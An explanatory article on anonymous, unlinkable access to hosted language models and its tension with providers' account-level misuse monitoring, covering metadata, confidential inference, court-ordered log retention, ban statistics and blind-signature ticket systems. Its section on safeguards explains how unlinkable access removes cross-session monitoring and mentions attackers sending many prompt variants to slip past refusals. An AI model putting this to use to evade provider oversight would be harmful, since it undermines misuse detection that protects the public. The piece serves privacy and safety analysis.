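# Anonymous AI Use and Account-Level Misuse Monitoring

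## What a provider can link, and what anonymity removes

Large language models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on servers that their providers control, and most people use them through an account. Providers refuse some requests on sight. They also look for misuse through account-level monitoring, which means studying what one account does over many sessions, or what several accounts do that seem to share an operator. A newer family of services lets people pay for and use the same models anonymously. The provider can read a query but cannot tell who sent it or which other queries came from the same person. Ken Liu and Erik Chi, two doctoral students who built one of these services, call this unlinkable inference ("inference" means running a trained model on an input). They explained it in a 2026 podcast, Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference”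 Can Help)*.

### What arrives with a query

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists the data the company collects when a subscriber uses ChatGPT. Account data includes the subscriber's name, contact details, date of birth, login credentials, payment information and transaction history. The browser or app adds the IP address, the browser's type and settings, and the date and time of the request. OpenAI also collects the device's name, operating system and identifiers, and estimates a rough location from the IP address. It collects the prompt and any attached files as well. Encryption protects all this data as it crosses the internet, but the prompt is readable text once it reaches the provider's server.

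Some accounts contain more identifying information. Anthropic announced in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that from July 8, 2026 it may ask consumer users to confirm their age or identity. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that for some users this can mean a scan of a government ID and a selfie.

Metadata is everything that accompanies a prompt without being part of it. Some of it points to a person, and some only groups queries together.

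| What the provider receives | Does it tie the query to a person? | Does it tie the query to other queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Yes, if the name or email address is real | Yes, for as long as the account lasts |
| Payment record | Usually, through the card issuer or bank | Yes, to everything the payment covers |
| Identity document | Yes | Only through the account that holds it |
| Network address | Through the internet provider's records, or a named account at the same address | Yes while the address stays the same, though households and offices share addresses |
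| Device and browser details | Only by a match with a known account | Often, even across accounts |
| Date and time | Only with outside knowledge | Weakly, through habits and bursts of use |
| Prompt text | If it contains a name, a CV or rare facts | If topics, files or turns of phrase recur |

A provider can link a user's conversations without a login, a name or a payment card. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) sorted about 172,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, by author. They treated each combination of scrambled network address and two routine browser headers (preferred language and software version) as one user, which gave them about 25,000 users. This method counts a person who changes device as two users.

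A company that calls a model from its own software sends the provider less information about individuals. It identifies itself with an API key, a secret string used to authorise and bill each request. The key links every request to one paying customer but doesn't necessarily reveal which employee or end user initiated it. OpenAI's customer agreements govern the content of these requests.

### One hundred medical questions, asked four ways

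Suppose a man with a newly diagnosed illness puts 100 questions about it to a hosted model over three months.

If he uses his real name, his only protection from the provider is its promises. The company can read his questions, combine them into a medical history, use earlier questions to shape later answers, hand them over in a lawsuit, and close his account.

If he opens the account under an invented name, with a fresh email address and a payment method that does not identify him, he has pseudonymity, which means a lasting alias in place of a name. The provider still sees that one customer asked all 100 questions and can still profile or ban that customer, but it does not know who he is. If he mentions his clinic and his job in a single question, or logs in once from a home address that the provider already knows, the provider can link all 100 questions to him.

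The user could instead have 100 fresh keys, each valid for one question and none traceable to the purchase, and a relay that replaces his network address. He is anonymous if the provider cannot pick him out from the group of people who might have sent a question. This group is called his anonymity set. For a relay service, Pham and colleagues take the set to be all the relay's users, including both people with a named history at the provider and people with no history there. A relay with six customers therefore offers little anonymity, however good its cryptography.

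For questions to be unlinkable, the provider must not know the senders' names and must also be unable to tell whether any two questions came from the same sender. An alias does not meet the second condition. If each question uses a fresh key and the provider has no other clue, five questions could be divided among senders in 52 ways, from one person asking all five to five people asking one each. If all five come through the same login, only the first possibility remains.

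Mathematicians state the condition as a guessing game. Liao (2025), in *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference*, considers an observer who tries to match the inputs people upload with the results people later fetch. Let *X* and *X′* be two situations that differ only in who goes with what, and let *X_A* be the event that the observer guesses the first. The system is unlinkable if

|Pr(*X_A* | *X*) − Pr(*X_A* | *X′*)| ≤ δ

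for some negligible δ. In words, the observer names the first situation about equally often whether or not it is the true one, so the guess carries no information. For the 100 questions, the two situations would be "one man sent both of these" and "two people did".

The provider in this arrangement still reads every question and can answer, refuse, store or classify it. But it cannot link the questions to see that they follow the course of one illness, and it has no account to close. Liu's examples in the Brave interview show when this does and doesn't protect users. Many people might ask where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto, so the question is sensitive only when a name is attached, but a CV followed by an hour of therapy talk identifies its author even without metadata. Subtler clues in text can also identify people. Pham and colleagues matched at least one anonymous conversation to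 its author for 50 to 75 percent of the programmers they tested and up to about 10 percent of general chat users, while wrongly matching at most 10 percent of people outside their records.

The last way is to encrypt the questions so that only protected hardware can decrypt them. The provider runs this hardware but cannot read what passes through it, so the questions stay confidential. Confidentiality is independent of anonymity. If the man logs in under his own name, the provider knows that he sent 100 requests, when he sent them and roughly how long they were, but not that they concern an illness. Liao's design instead conceals who is asking, but the computer that runs the model works on unencrypted data.

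### Why a temporary chat is not anonymous

ChatGPT and Claude both offer chat modes that sound anonymous but still let the provider keep a copy of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, temporary chats stay out of the user's history and out of model training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. It may also draw on the user's earlier conversations during the chat for limited safety purposes. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, the company keeps Claude's incognito chats for 30 days by default, the model can still read the user's profile preferences, and an employer that owns the account can export the chats. On its commercial plans, Anthropic keeps a chat for up to two years if its classifiers flag a violation, and keeps the classifiers' scores for up to seven years.

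The user stays logged in while using incognito mode, so each query is still linked to the account. The mode changes what the user sees later and what the company trains on. Liu describes it as a feature of the user interface, which is more accurate than Chi's claim in the Brave interview that it is "completely a scam", because both companies disclose the retention on their help pages.

A court can also override a provider's promise to delete data after 30 days. In their lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times and other plaintiffs demanded that the company retain consumer ChatGPT and API data. OpenAI called the demand sweeping and unnecessary, and restricted access to the data to a small, audited legal and security team. A provider that never received information linking people to their queries would have had none to preserve.

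### Hardware that the provider cannot read

Confidential inference means using a hosted model without revealing the prompt to the host. It usually relies on a sealed area of a processor, with memory that the machine's owner cannot inspect. Before sending the prompt, the user's device must check that the sealed area is genuine and runs the expected software. It does this by remote attestation, in which the hardware returns a cryptographically signed measurement of the code it has loaded. The device then sends the prompt, encrypted so that only a key inside the sealed area can decrypt it.

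Apple's service for iPhones and Macs is the most fully documented example. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device encrypts each request so that only a small set of verified servers can decrypt it. The server deletes the data once it has replied, and even Apple's administrators cannot read it before then. Apple publishes the software so that outsiders can compare it with what the servers attest to running. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* reports that the company has since extended the same requirements to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's chips.

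Apple also makes requests unlinkable to the customers who send them. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) traces how a device first proves to an identity service that it is entitled to use the system, then receives a token that it later exchanges for one-time tokens. The tokens depend on blind signatures, which let the signer check that a token is valid without identifying its owner. Another company's relay hides the device's network address. As a result, Apple's identity service can identify the customer but cannot read the request, and the server that decrypts the request cannot identify the customer.

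In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app that runs on Private Processing, WhatsApp's existing confidential-inference system. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, Meta promises processing in an environment that "even Meta can't see". The word "incognito" therefore implies much stronger privacy at Meta than at Anthropic.

These guarantees have limits. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the common assumption that the provider follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can. It excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through such things as timing or power use. *Whisper Leak* (2025) demonstrated timing leaks even in ordinary encrypted chats. Across 28 models, an eavesdropper could often infer a conversation's topic from the size and timing of the encrypted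 packets alone, and could pick out a chosen topic even when only one conversation in 10,000 concerned it.

Confidential inference also needs the cooperation of whoever hosts the model, while an anonymising relay does not. Pham and colleagues say relays have spread because they therefore work with almost any provider's models, including the closed ones people most want to use.

### What happens to the safeguards

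A single-session safeguard assesses one conversation without using information from others. Examples include classifiers, which are separate programs that score prompts and answers for danger, and the refusals that a provider trains into its model. Stateful monitoring accumulates evidence over several sessions or accounts.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Any single variation looks like a lone failed attempt. The company argues that espionage and extortion campaigns also become visible only across many requests. Since June 9, 2026, it has therefore kept prompts and outputs from its most capable class of models for 30 days. This applies even to organisations that previously had zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider stores nothing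 after serving the answer.

But stored prompts are of limited use unless an analyst can tell which ones belong together, and analysts usually rely on the account for that. Unlinkable inference removes the account and leaves the text. Refusals and classifiers work as before because they need only the current conversation. Stateful monitoring loses its usual way of linking conversations. An analyst can still group hundreds of near-identical prompts by their text, but the separate steps of a network intrusion may have no visible similarity to link them.

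Confidential inference can remove both kinds. A classifier on the provider's ordinary servers would receive only encrypted data. The model can still refuse requests, since refusals happen inside the protected hardware, and an engineer can install a classifier there too and let it block answers. Alerting a human reviewer is harder, because the alert would have to carry information out of a system that is supposed to release none. Apple's rule against keeping user data after the reply also means the server has no record of earlier requests. If the service still requires a login, its operator can count each account's requests but not read them. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise Meta's AI system if the company itself cannot see what people asked.

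The argument mostly concerns three kinds of misuse, which leave different traces. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a few crucial answers, perhaps from one account, over weeks or months of laboratory work. A cyber attack can generate thousands of requests in hours or days from one or a few accounts. An influence operation, which spreads propaganda through fake personas, tends to run for months across many accounts and produce texts that look harmless individually.

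The dispute is over whether providers should be able to link queries at all. Defenders of account-level monitoring argue that the worst misuse becomes visible only over time, as in the campaigns that providers describe in their threat reports, and that a provider that cannot connect sessions can neither find such campaigns nor block them. Defenders of anonymous access argue that linked histories of people's most private questions are dangerous in themselves, that safeguards on each conversation can provide much of the protection, and that capable attackers get around account checks anyway. Some cryptographers propose avoiding this choice with systems that let a provider exclude an abuser without learning who the abuser is.

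## The case for anonymous access

Liu and Chi run the Open Anonymity Project, a research effort at Stanford and the University of Michigan. In their February 2026 post *Unlinkable Inference as a User Privacy Architecture*, they argue, as do others, that people confide in language models more than they ever did in search engines, and that an account links these confidences into a profile of one person. The company that holds the profile promises to protect it, but the company can change its promise, a thief can steal the data, and a court can order its disclosure. Proponents therefore argue that users should rely on a system in which the company never learns who sent a query or which queries came from the same person.

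Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, who work on the Ethereum blockchain, reach the same conclusion by looking at how customers pay. Their paper, *ZK API Usage Credits*, describes two ways to pay for each use of a model. A customer can register an email address and a card, which ties every request to a real identity, or make a cryptocurrency payment for every request, which is slow and expensive and leaves a trail of transactions. They want a customer to be able to deposit 100 digital dollars once and send 500 queries, with the provider guaranteed payment but unable to tell that the queries came from the same depositor.

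Neither pair asks providers to stop refusing dangerous requests. Crapis and Buterin even propose that customers post a second deposit, which the provider can destroy if a prompt breaks its rules.

### What people tell a model

Liu said in the Brave interview that nobody holds therapy sessions with Google Search. He also thinks that a single chatbot company now receives questions that people once split among a search engine, a tax consultant and an email provider.

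*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) measured how often people reveal personal data in conversations with ChatGPT. They did so in more than 35 percent of turns when they treated it as a companion, compared with 18 to 20 percent when they treated it as an adviser or assistant. The rate was also higher when ChatGPT behaved in a humanlike way (26 percent of turns, compared with 20). The highest rates, above 50 percent, came from job searches and email drafting. These tasks require personal details, such as a work history for a cover letter or a recipient for an email, so much of this disclosure comes from the task rather than a wish to confide.

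There is less evidence about confiding. Only two students raised the subject in interviews for *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026). One described typing long "brain dumps" to ChatGPT, with fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend. The other had seen friends and relatives do this but did not do it. The figures from *Bowling with ChatGPT* cover only chats, so they don't establish Liu's contrast with search engines, which people have always asked about symptoms and debts. However, the argument depends only on chat histories holding a lot of personal information, which they do.

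Being careful about what they type is a weak defence for account holders, because people are poor at judging what their writing reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the United States to judge what a model could infer about a writer from short texts, and participants did little better than chance. Anonymous users have the same problem, since someone who can't tell what a text gives away can't tell when a question identifies its author.

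### How separate questions become a profile

Liu calls a question like the one about antidepressants identity-bound because it is sensitive only when the asker is known. A content-bound question, such as one that includes an account of a divorce, is sensitive in itself. Anonymity does little to protect these questions, which Liu says need other techniques.

An account also makes some questions sensitive that would not be sensitive on their own. A participant in the online discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal gave the example of a person who asks about a local restaurant and, in another session, about how to overthrow the Iranian government. If an account links the two questions, the provider can associate a dissident with a particular neighbourhood, which it could not do from either question alone.

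Linking just two questions can be enough to identify the person who asked them. Suppose that in a country of ten million people, one question reveals a trait that one person in 10,000 has, such as a rare illness. That leaves 1,000 candidates. A second question reveals an unrelated trait that one person in 1,000 has, such as an unusual job, which on its own leaves 10,000. If the provider knows that the same person asked both, the expected number of candidates falls to one (10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 1,000).

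The calculation gives the same result if both facts appear in one conversation, and no ticket can prevent that. The chat program described in the Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat* uses a new key for each session, not for each message, so the provider can still read a session as a whole. The project claims that an observer of 100 requests cannot tell whether they came from 100 people or one. This is true of the keys, but Pham's matching results show that the claim is too strong for the text of the requests.

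Participants in the online discussion raised that objection early. One wrote that there was little point in hiding an identity if the prompts were exposed, and another that long use would reveal anyone's identity. A defender replied that payment and content are separate layers, and that nobody rejects web encryption just because websites can also recognise a browser by its settings. The reply is fair but limited. Anonymous payment removes the easy and reliable way to link a person's queries, but they might still be linked with more effort and less certainty. Whether that protection is enough depends on who is trying to identify the person and how much effort they make.

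Pham and colleagues write that a provider could use a profile to train better models, study behaviour to guide business and safety decisions, and target advertisements. Chi thinks that AI agents will become people's entry point to shops, services and the rest of the internet, and that a company which runs the agent and knows its user intimately could decide what that person sees. He formerly worked on content moderation and recommendation at ByteDance, which may be why he thinks of profiles as a means of influence. This is still a forecast, and Liu conceded in the same interview that there has not yet been time for anyone to use people's AI data in a really bad way. He worries that the law will come only after the data has been collected.

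Many users want an AI to remember them, but a provider that can't link sessions can't recall a user's allergies or half-finished novel. Liu proposes what he calls the secretary model, in which a smaller AI model, on the user's own device or in sealed hardware, would store everything about the user and handle most requests. It would send only the hard ones to a stronger remote model, anonymously and with as little context as each needs, much as a human secretary can book a flight without giving the airline the employer's other records. Liu and Chi described this as the next stage of their work, so users who want memory today mostly have to accept an account.

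### Promises and court orders

Providers limit what data they keep and who may look at it. Critics reply that providers can change these limits, as Anthropic changed its policies on retention and identity checks in 2026. Anthropic announced both changes, and customers who disliked them could leave, but they could not count on the earlier terms lasting as long as they used the service.

The terms may also permit more than users suppose. A user sued OpenAI over privacy, and the company argued in August 2026 that she had agreed to terms that let it disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two other users filed a proposed class action the next month, alleging that workers at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent.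 An independent audit could settle that allegation. Audits are the best answer defenders of accounts have on this point, since an auditor can check who opened which record and why.

Even if an audit confirms that a company deletes its users' chats, a court can order the company to keep them. The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles without permission, and they wanted users' chats to see how often ChatGPT reproduced the articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had deleted themselves. The requirement to keep new chats ended in late September.

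The publishers also asked for 120 million chat logs, and OpenAI bargained them down to 20 million, according to a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. The logs were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that the sample excluded business, education and API customers. The logs therefore all came from consumers, who have no legal department to negotiate for them.

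Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the sample in November 2025. OpenAI proposed to search the chats itself and produce only those that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang rejected this, as did District Judge Sidney Stein, who upheld her orders on January 5, 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI states in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it complied. In March Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing articles and books, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the case needs a trial.

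So a court can override a promise to delete, even for millions of people who have nothing to do with the dispute. It is less clear how much privacy those people lost. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang found OpenAI had not shown a risk to users' privacy, because the company would first strip identifying details from the logs and a protective order would restrict who could read them. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein as agreeing that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. Defenders of accounts can cite this as an example of the legal process working as it should.

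But the judges protected users by separating the text from the person's identity, which Liu and Chi want to do before the text reaches the provider. The timing matters because OpenAI could still have the originals, with accounts attached, when a court in another case asks for names. Removing identifying details from finished conversations is also hard. Сизов reports that OpenAI's first delivery contained so many redactions that the court called it unusable. The publishers see obstruction, and in July 2026 they asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

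Police, employers and divorcing spouses are much more interested than copyright plaintiffs in who wrote a chat. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warns that conversations about health or legal trouble lack the protection that people may expect, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his company "could be required to produce" a user's most sensitive chats in a lawsuit. In Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), one lawyer proposes separating chats from identities so thoroughly that producing an attributable record becomes technically infeasible. A judge could still order the operator of an anonymous service to start collecting names, but the order would affect only future queries.

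Opponents reply that some of these demands deserve an answer. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company processes requests from governments and police for conversation content, other records and emergency disclosures. It also lists 15,079 reports of child sexual exploitation that Anthropic sent to the American clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026. Most came from software that matches uploaded files against known abuse images. That software would work just as well on anonymous uploads, but investigators would receive an image without an account. In 2025 Forbes reported that a warrant in an investigation of child-abuse websites required OpenAI to identify a user from prompts he had described to an undercover agent. Unlinkable inference would have prevented OpenAI from identifying him, and its advocates have to count this as a drawback.

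### Theft and accident

Companies can also expose records by accident. In March 2023 a software bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of about 1.2 percent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including chat text.

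Anonymity would have helped with the first bug, which put names next to billing details, because an unlinkable service doesn't have those details. In the second case, the text itself was exposed, so anonymity wouldn't have protected a user who had pasted in a CV. Shorter retention helps in both kinds of case because it leaves less data to steal, and users don't have to do anything. It does little to protect the histories that people keep so they can return to old conversations.

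An anonymous service can become a target too. If the company in the middle sees both payments and prompts, a thief can get both by breaching that company alone. Liu therefore insists that the middle layer must not see prompts or answers, and the Open Anonymity Project's program stores conversations only in the user's browser. Customers of many commercial relays have to trust the relay instead, and Pham and colleagues note that these customers have no formal proof that it handles prompts properly.

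### Whether watched people ask less

People who expect to be recorded may avoid certain subjects altogether, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Much of the evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US National Security Agency monitored the internet. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent after the revelations, depending on the measure, and that a rising trend turned into a falling one. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker had people rate 282 search terms for sensitivity and used Google's data on searches for those terms in 11 countries. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government, though by only a few percent.

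Both studies compare different periods, so other events could explain part of the change. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing two months before the revelations had sent many readers to articles on terrorism, and their interest would have faded anyway. Marthews and Tucker's comparison between more and less sensitive terms guards against this better than a simple before-and-after count.

The result may not apply to chatbots, for two reasons. The 2013 studies concern a government that can prosecute, whereas a chatbot's logs belong to a company, even if a government can ask for them. People in those studies were also reacting to a burst of news, while chat logging is ongoing and most users seem to ignore it. The disclosure rates in *Bowling with ChatGPT* give little sign that users in general are afraid to speak. Any chilling effect is probably limited to a minority of users and a few subjects,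 such as immigration status or abortion where it is illegal, so an average over all users would not show it.

### Bans that go wrong

Monitoring also flags people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals per ban | 398,000 ÷ 11,400,000 | 3.5 percent |
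| Reversals per appeal | 42,000 ÷ 398,000 | 10.6 percent |
| Reversals per ban | 42,000 ÷ 11,400,000 | 0.37 percent |

The last two figures are both poor estimates of the share of bans that were wrongful. The true share would be 0.37 percent only if every banned user who didn't appeal deserved the ban. It would be 10.6 percent, or about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months, only if those who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did. Guilty accounts are probably more common among those who didn't appeal, because a spammer with a thousand throwaway accounts opens another thousand instead of appealing. But that group also includes innocent people who didn't know they could appeal or didn't think it worth the trouble.

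The count of reversals is also an imprecise measure of wrongful bans. Anthropic judges the appeals against its own decisions, and may reject good ones or accept bad ones. Some appeals in the period presumably concern earlier bans, and others were still undecided in June. The ban total covers breaches of the usage policy, the terms of service and the rules on which countries Anthropic serves, so not every ban comes from a finding of dangerous use. It also counts accounts, not people. At least tens of thousands of bans were wrong by Anthropic's own judgement, but the true number is unknown.

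A mistaken account ban can cut a person off from a tool they need for work. In an unlinkable service, a false alarm means one refused query, or at worst the loss of one session and its deposit, and the next session carries no record of it. This makes the service attractive to innocent users, but abusers benefit in the same way. An account also gives an innocent user standing to complain. If a classifier wrongly blocks an anonymous customer, they can rephrase the question but have no ban to appeal and no record of good conduct to cite.

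### Running a model at home

Opponents of anonymous access can answer that it is mostly unnecessary because some capable models are open-weight, which means that their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. A person who runs one on a private machine sends no prompts to anyone, and so gets both confidentiality and anonymity. The Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents, gives similar advice. Vachon, in *HRF's AI and Individual Rights Newsletter*, tells people who fear state surveillance to keep sensitive information out of public models or to use vetted models that they host themselves, offline. Someone whose safety depends on keeping a question private is better off following this advice than using any relay, because a relay still shows the question to the provider.

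In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin (2026) writes that he is "deeply scared" of a world in which people routinely feed their whole lives to cloud-based AI. He ran Qwen3.5, an open-weight Chinese model, locally on several machines. He finds anything slower than 50 tokens, or word fragments, a second annoying. The version with 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) produced 90 tokens a second on a laptop with a high-end graphics card. A version about three and a half times as large would not fit on that laptop and ran at 18 to 22 tokens a second on two other machines.

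The smaller model transcribed, summarised and translated well enough, and wrote a working game of Snake on the first attempt. It failed at a harder piece of cryptographic programming, even after repeated corrections, so Buterin sent the problem to Claude, which solved it on the first try. He concludes that local models can't do many of the tasks he cares about most, and for those he wants anonymous access to remote models. He would add sealed hardware and a local model that strips out private details as further layers of privacy protection.

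Larger open-weight models come closer to the hosted ones, but the hardware to run them is expensive. One participant in the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal put the hardware for a leading open model at about $50,000. *Conversations-32*, a newsletter, estimates $250,000 for a setup comparable to a Claude subscription that costs $2,400 a year. Spread over five years, that hardware costs about 20 times as much as the subscription, before electricity. Both estimates will soon be out of date, but most people can't afford even the lower one. Buterin suggests that friends buy a machine together, though they would have to trust whoever keeps it.

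A customer can also rent an open-weight model that runs in sealed hardware, which avoids the expense and hides the prompt. Anonymous access to hosted models whose providers can read prompts is therefore most valuable for work that open models do badly, such as Buterin's cryptographic code. Misusers also have the most to gain from hosted models in this kind of work, and providers are least willing to stop requiring accounts for it.

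## How a paid query is separated from its sender

A provider that doesn't ask who its customers are still has to know that they have paid. An ordinary account reveals both, because the login that shows a balance also shows whose balance it is. Anonymous services separate the two by giving customers a proof of payment that they can present later without a name, even if they paid under their real one. Nobody must be able to forge the proof or trace it back to the purchase. A numbered voucher is traceable, since the seller can record which number went to which buyer.

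Most designs in this field use blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the early 1980s and later used for digital cash. Crapis and Buterin's usage credits rely instead on zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

### A signature on a hidden number

A blind signature is a signature on a message that the signer cannot see. *Private API Credits*, by the Ethereum software company Chainbound, compares the process to signing a ballot sealed inside an envelope, with a sheet of carbon paper on top of the ballot. An official checks the voter's identity and signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the ballot. Whoever counts the votes can see that the ballot is genuine, but the official never saw it and can't tell whose it is. For an AI service, the ballot is a random number picked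 by the customer's software, and the official is the company that issues tickets.

RSA, a long-established signature system, can do this with arithmetic. The issuer publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. Everyone calculates modulo *n*, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. The issuer chooses the three numbers so that raising a number to the power *d* and then raising the result to the power *e* gives back the original number. In a small example, *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and a customer's ticket number is 5.

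| Step | Who does it | Calculation modulo 33 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a random blinding factor | Customer | None | 2 |
| Blind the ticket number | Customer | 5 × 2³ = 40 | 7 |
| Sign the blinded number | Issuer | 7⁷ | 28 |
| Remove the blinding factor | Customer | 28 ÷ 2 | 14 |
| Check the signature | Anyone | 14³ = 2,744 | 5 |

The issuer sees only 7 and returns 28. Because the issuer's secret power turns 2³ back into 2, 28 is the true signature on 5 multiplied by 2. The customer divides out the 2 to get 14, and anyone who knows the public numbers can confirm that 14 is a valid signature on 5.

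When the customer later spends the ticket, the issuer can't use its records to work out who bought it. The records contain the blinded number 7 and its signature 28, while the ticket shows the number 5 and the signature 14. Another valid ticket, with the number 2 and the signature 29, fits the same record just as well, because a blinding factor of 26 would have turned 2 into 7. (The cube of 26 leaves 20 when divided by 33, and 2 × 20 = 40, which leaves 7.) For each of the 20 numbers below 33 that share no factor with 33, exactly one blinding factor gives 7. A faster computer wouldn't help the issuer, because its record of the purchase contains no information about which ticket the customer received.

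These numbers are far too small for real use. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the secret *d*, whereas *n* in a typical modern RSA key has more than 600 digits. The toy version also lets customers forge tickets. A customer could pick 14, cube it modulo 33 to get 5, and present 5 as a ticket number with 14 as the issuer's signature. Real systems prevent this by signing a hash of the ticket number, a scrambled digest that nobody can reverse.

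*A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services* (Mao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to define each of the two guarantees such a system needs. In the first, a dishonest issuer signs tickets for two customers, later sees both finished tickets, and has to say which customer got which. Its chance of being right should be at most negligibly better than half. In the second, a dishonest customer tries to produce one more valid signature than they paid for, and should almost never succeed.

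Mao and colleagues use a partially blind signature, a variant in which the issuer can read an agreed part of the message, such as an expiry date. A provider could then sell a month of unlimited use as well as single calls. The readable part has to be the same for many customers, because an expiry time as precise as 2:03:27 p.m. on May 9 could identify the ticket's buyer.

A ticket is a piece of data, so its owner can copy it. The service therefore keeps a list of spent ticket numbers and refuses any number already on it. This list grows with every query. Chainbound suggests making all tickets expire at fixed intervals so that the service can empty the list each time. The service can also compress the list, but it will then occasionally reject an unspent ticket.

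### From ticket to key

OpenAI and Anthropic accept API keys, not blind-signed tickets, so an anonymous service that uses their models has to exchange tickets for keys. The Open Anonymity Project's *Open Anonymity Station* describes the server that does this, which the project calls a station.

The customer's browser creates ticket numbers, blinds them and sends them to the ticket issuer. The issuer checks that the customer is entitled to tickets and signs them, and the browser removes the blinding. To start a chat, the browser sends a finished ticket to a station, which has an account with OpenRouter, a company that passes queries on to many model providers. After checking the ticket, the station gets a short-lived API key from OpenRouter and gives it to the browser. The browser uses this key to send prompts directly to OpenRouter, so they never pass through the station.

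The Open Anonymity Project's ticket system uses code that Cloudflare, an internet security company, published for Privacy Pass, a standard that lets people who have solved one CAPTCHA skip later ones without being tracked. According to Chainbound, the search engine Kagi also uses Privacy Pass so that subscribers' searches aren't tied to their accounts. The chat program was still free in May 2026. Liu told Brave that the university was paying for it and that he and Chi would have to set up payments when they could no longer afford to keep it free.

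| Party | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket issuer | Who asks for tickets, how many and when; the blinded numbers | The finished tickets; the prompts |
| Station | A valid ticket, the time, the connection's network address, and the key it hands out | Who obtained the ticket; the prompts |
| Verifier | The station's privacy settings and evidence of who owns the key | Who obtained the ticket; the prompts |
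| OpenRouter | The key, the prompts and answers, the time, and the browser's network address unless something hides it | Who obtained the ticket |
| Model provider | The prompts and answers, arriving from OpenRouter | Who obtained the ticket; the browser's connection |

The verifier is needed because the station owns the OpenRouter account and could change its privacy settings. It runs in a sealed area of an AMD processor, its code is public, and it uses OpenRouter's interface to check the station's settings and confirm that the keys belong to the station. The project concludes that users need not trust any component it operates. They still have to trust AMD's hardware, OpenRouter's answers about its own settings, and the program in their browser. A tampered program could secretly mark the tickets it creates, which would defeat the blinding.

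One operator can run both the issuer and the station with the same software. The blinded numbers in the issuer's records still don't match the ticket numbers in the station's records, but the operator can compare times and network addresses. If only one person obtained a ticket this morning and someone spends a ticket a minute later, the match is obvious. Chainbound recommends that the customer's software wait before spending a ticket and use a relay to hide the network address for one of the two steps.

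The project claims to hide the sender of a prompt from the model provider, but not the prompt itself. Tickets alone are not enough to hide the sender, because the browser connects directly to OpenRouter and a customer who always connects from home shows the same IP address with every new key. A blind signature does not change that address, but a virtual private network (VPN) or Tor, a volunteer-run anonymity network, can replace it.

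Tickets also do not protect the secrets in a prompt. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a test in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. The test revealed a breach or misuse, and OpenRouter disconnected three of the companies that host models for it. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in sealed hardware.

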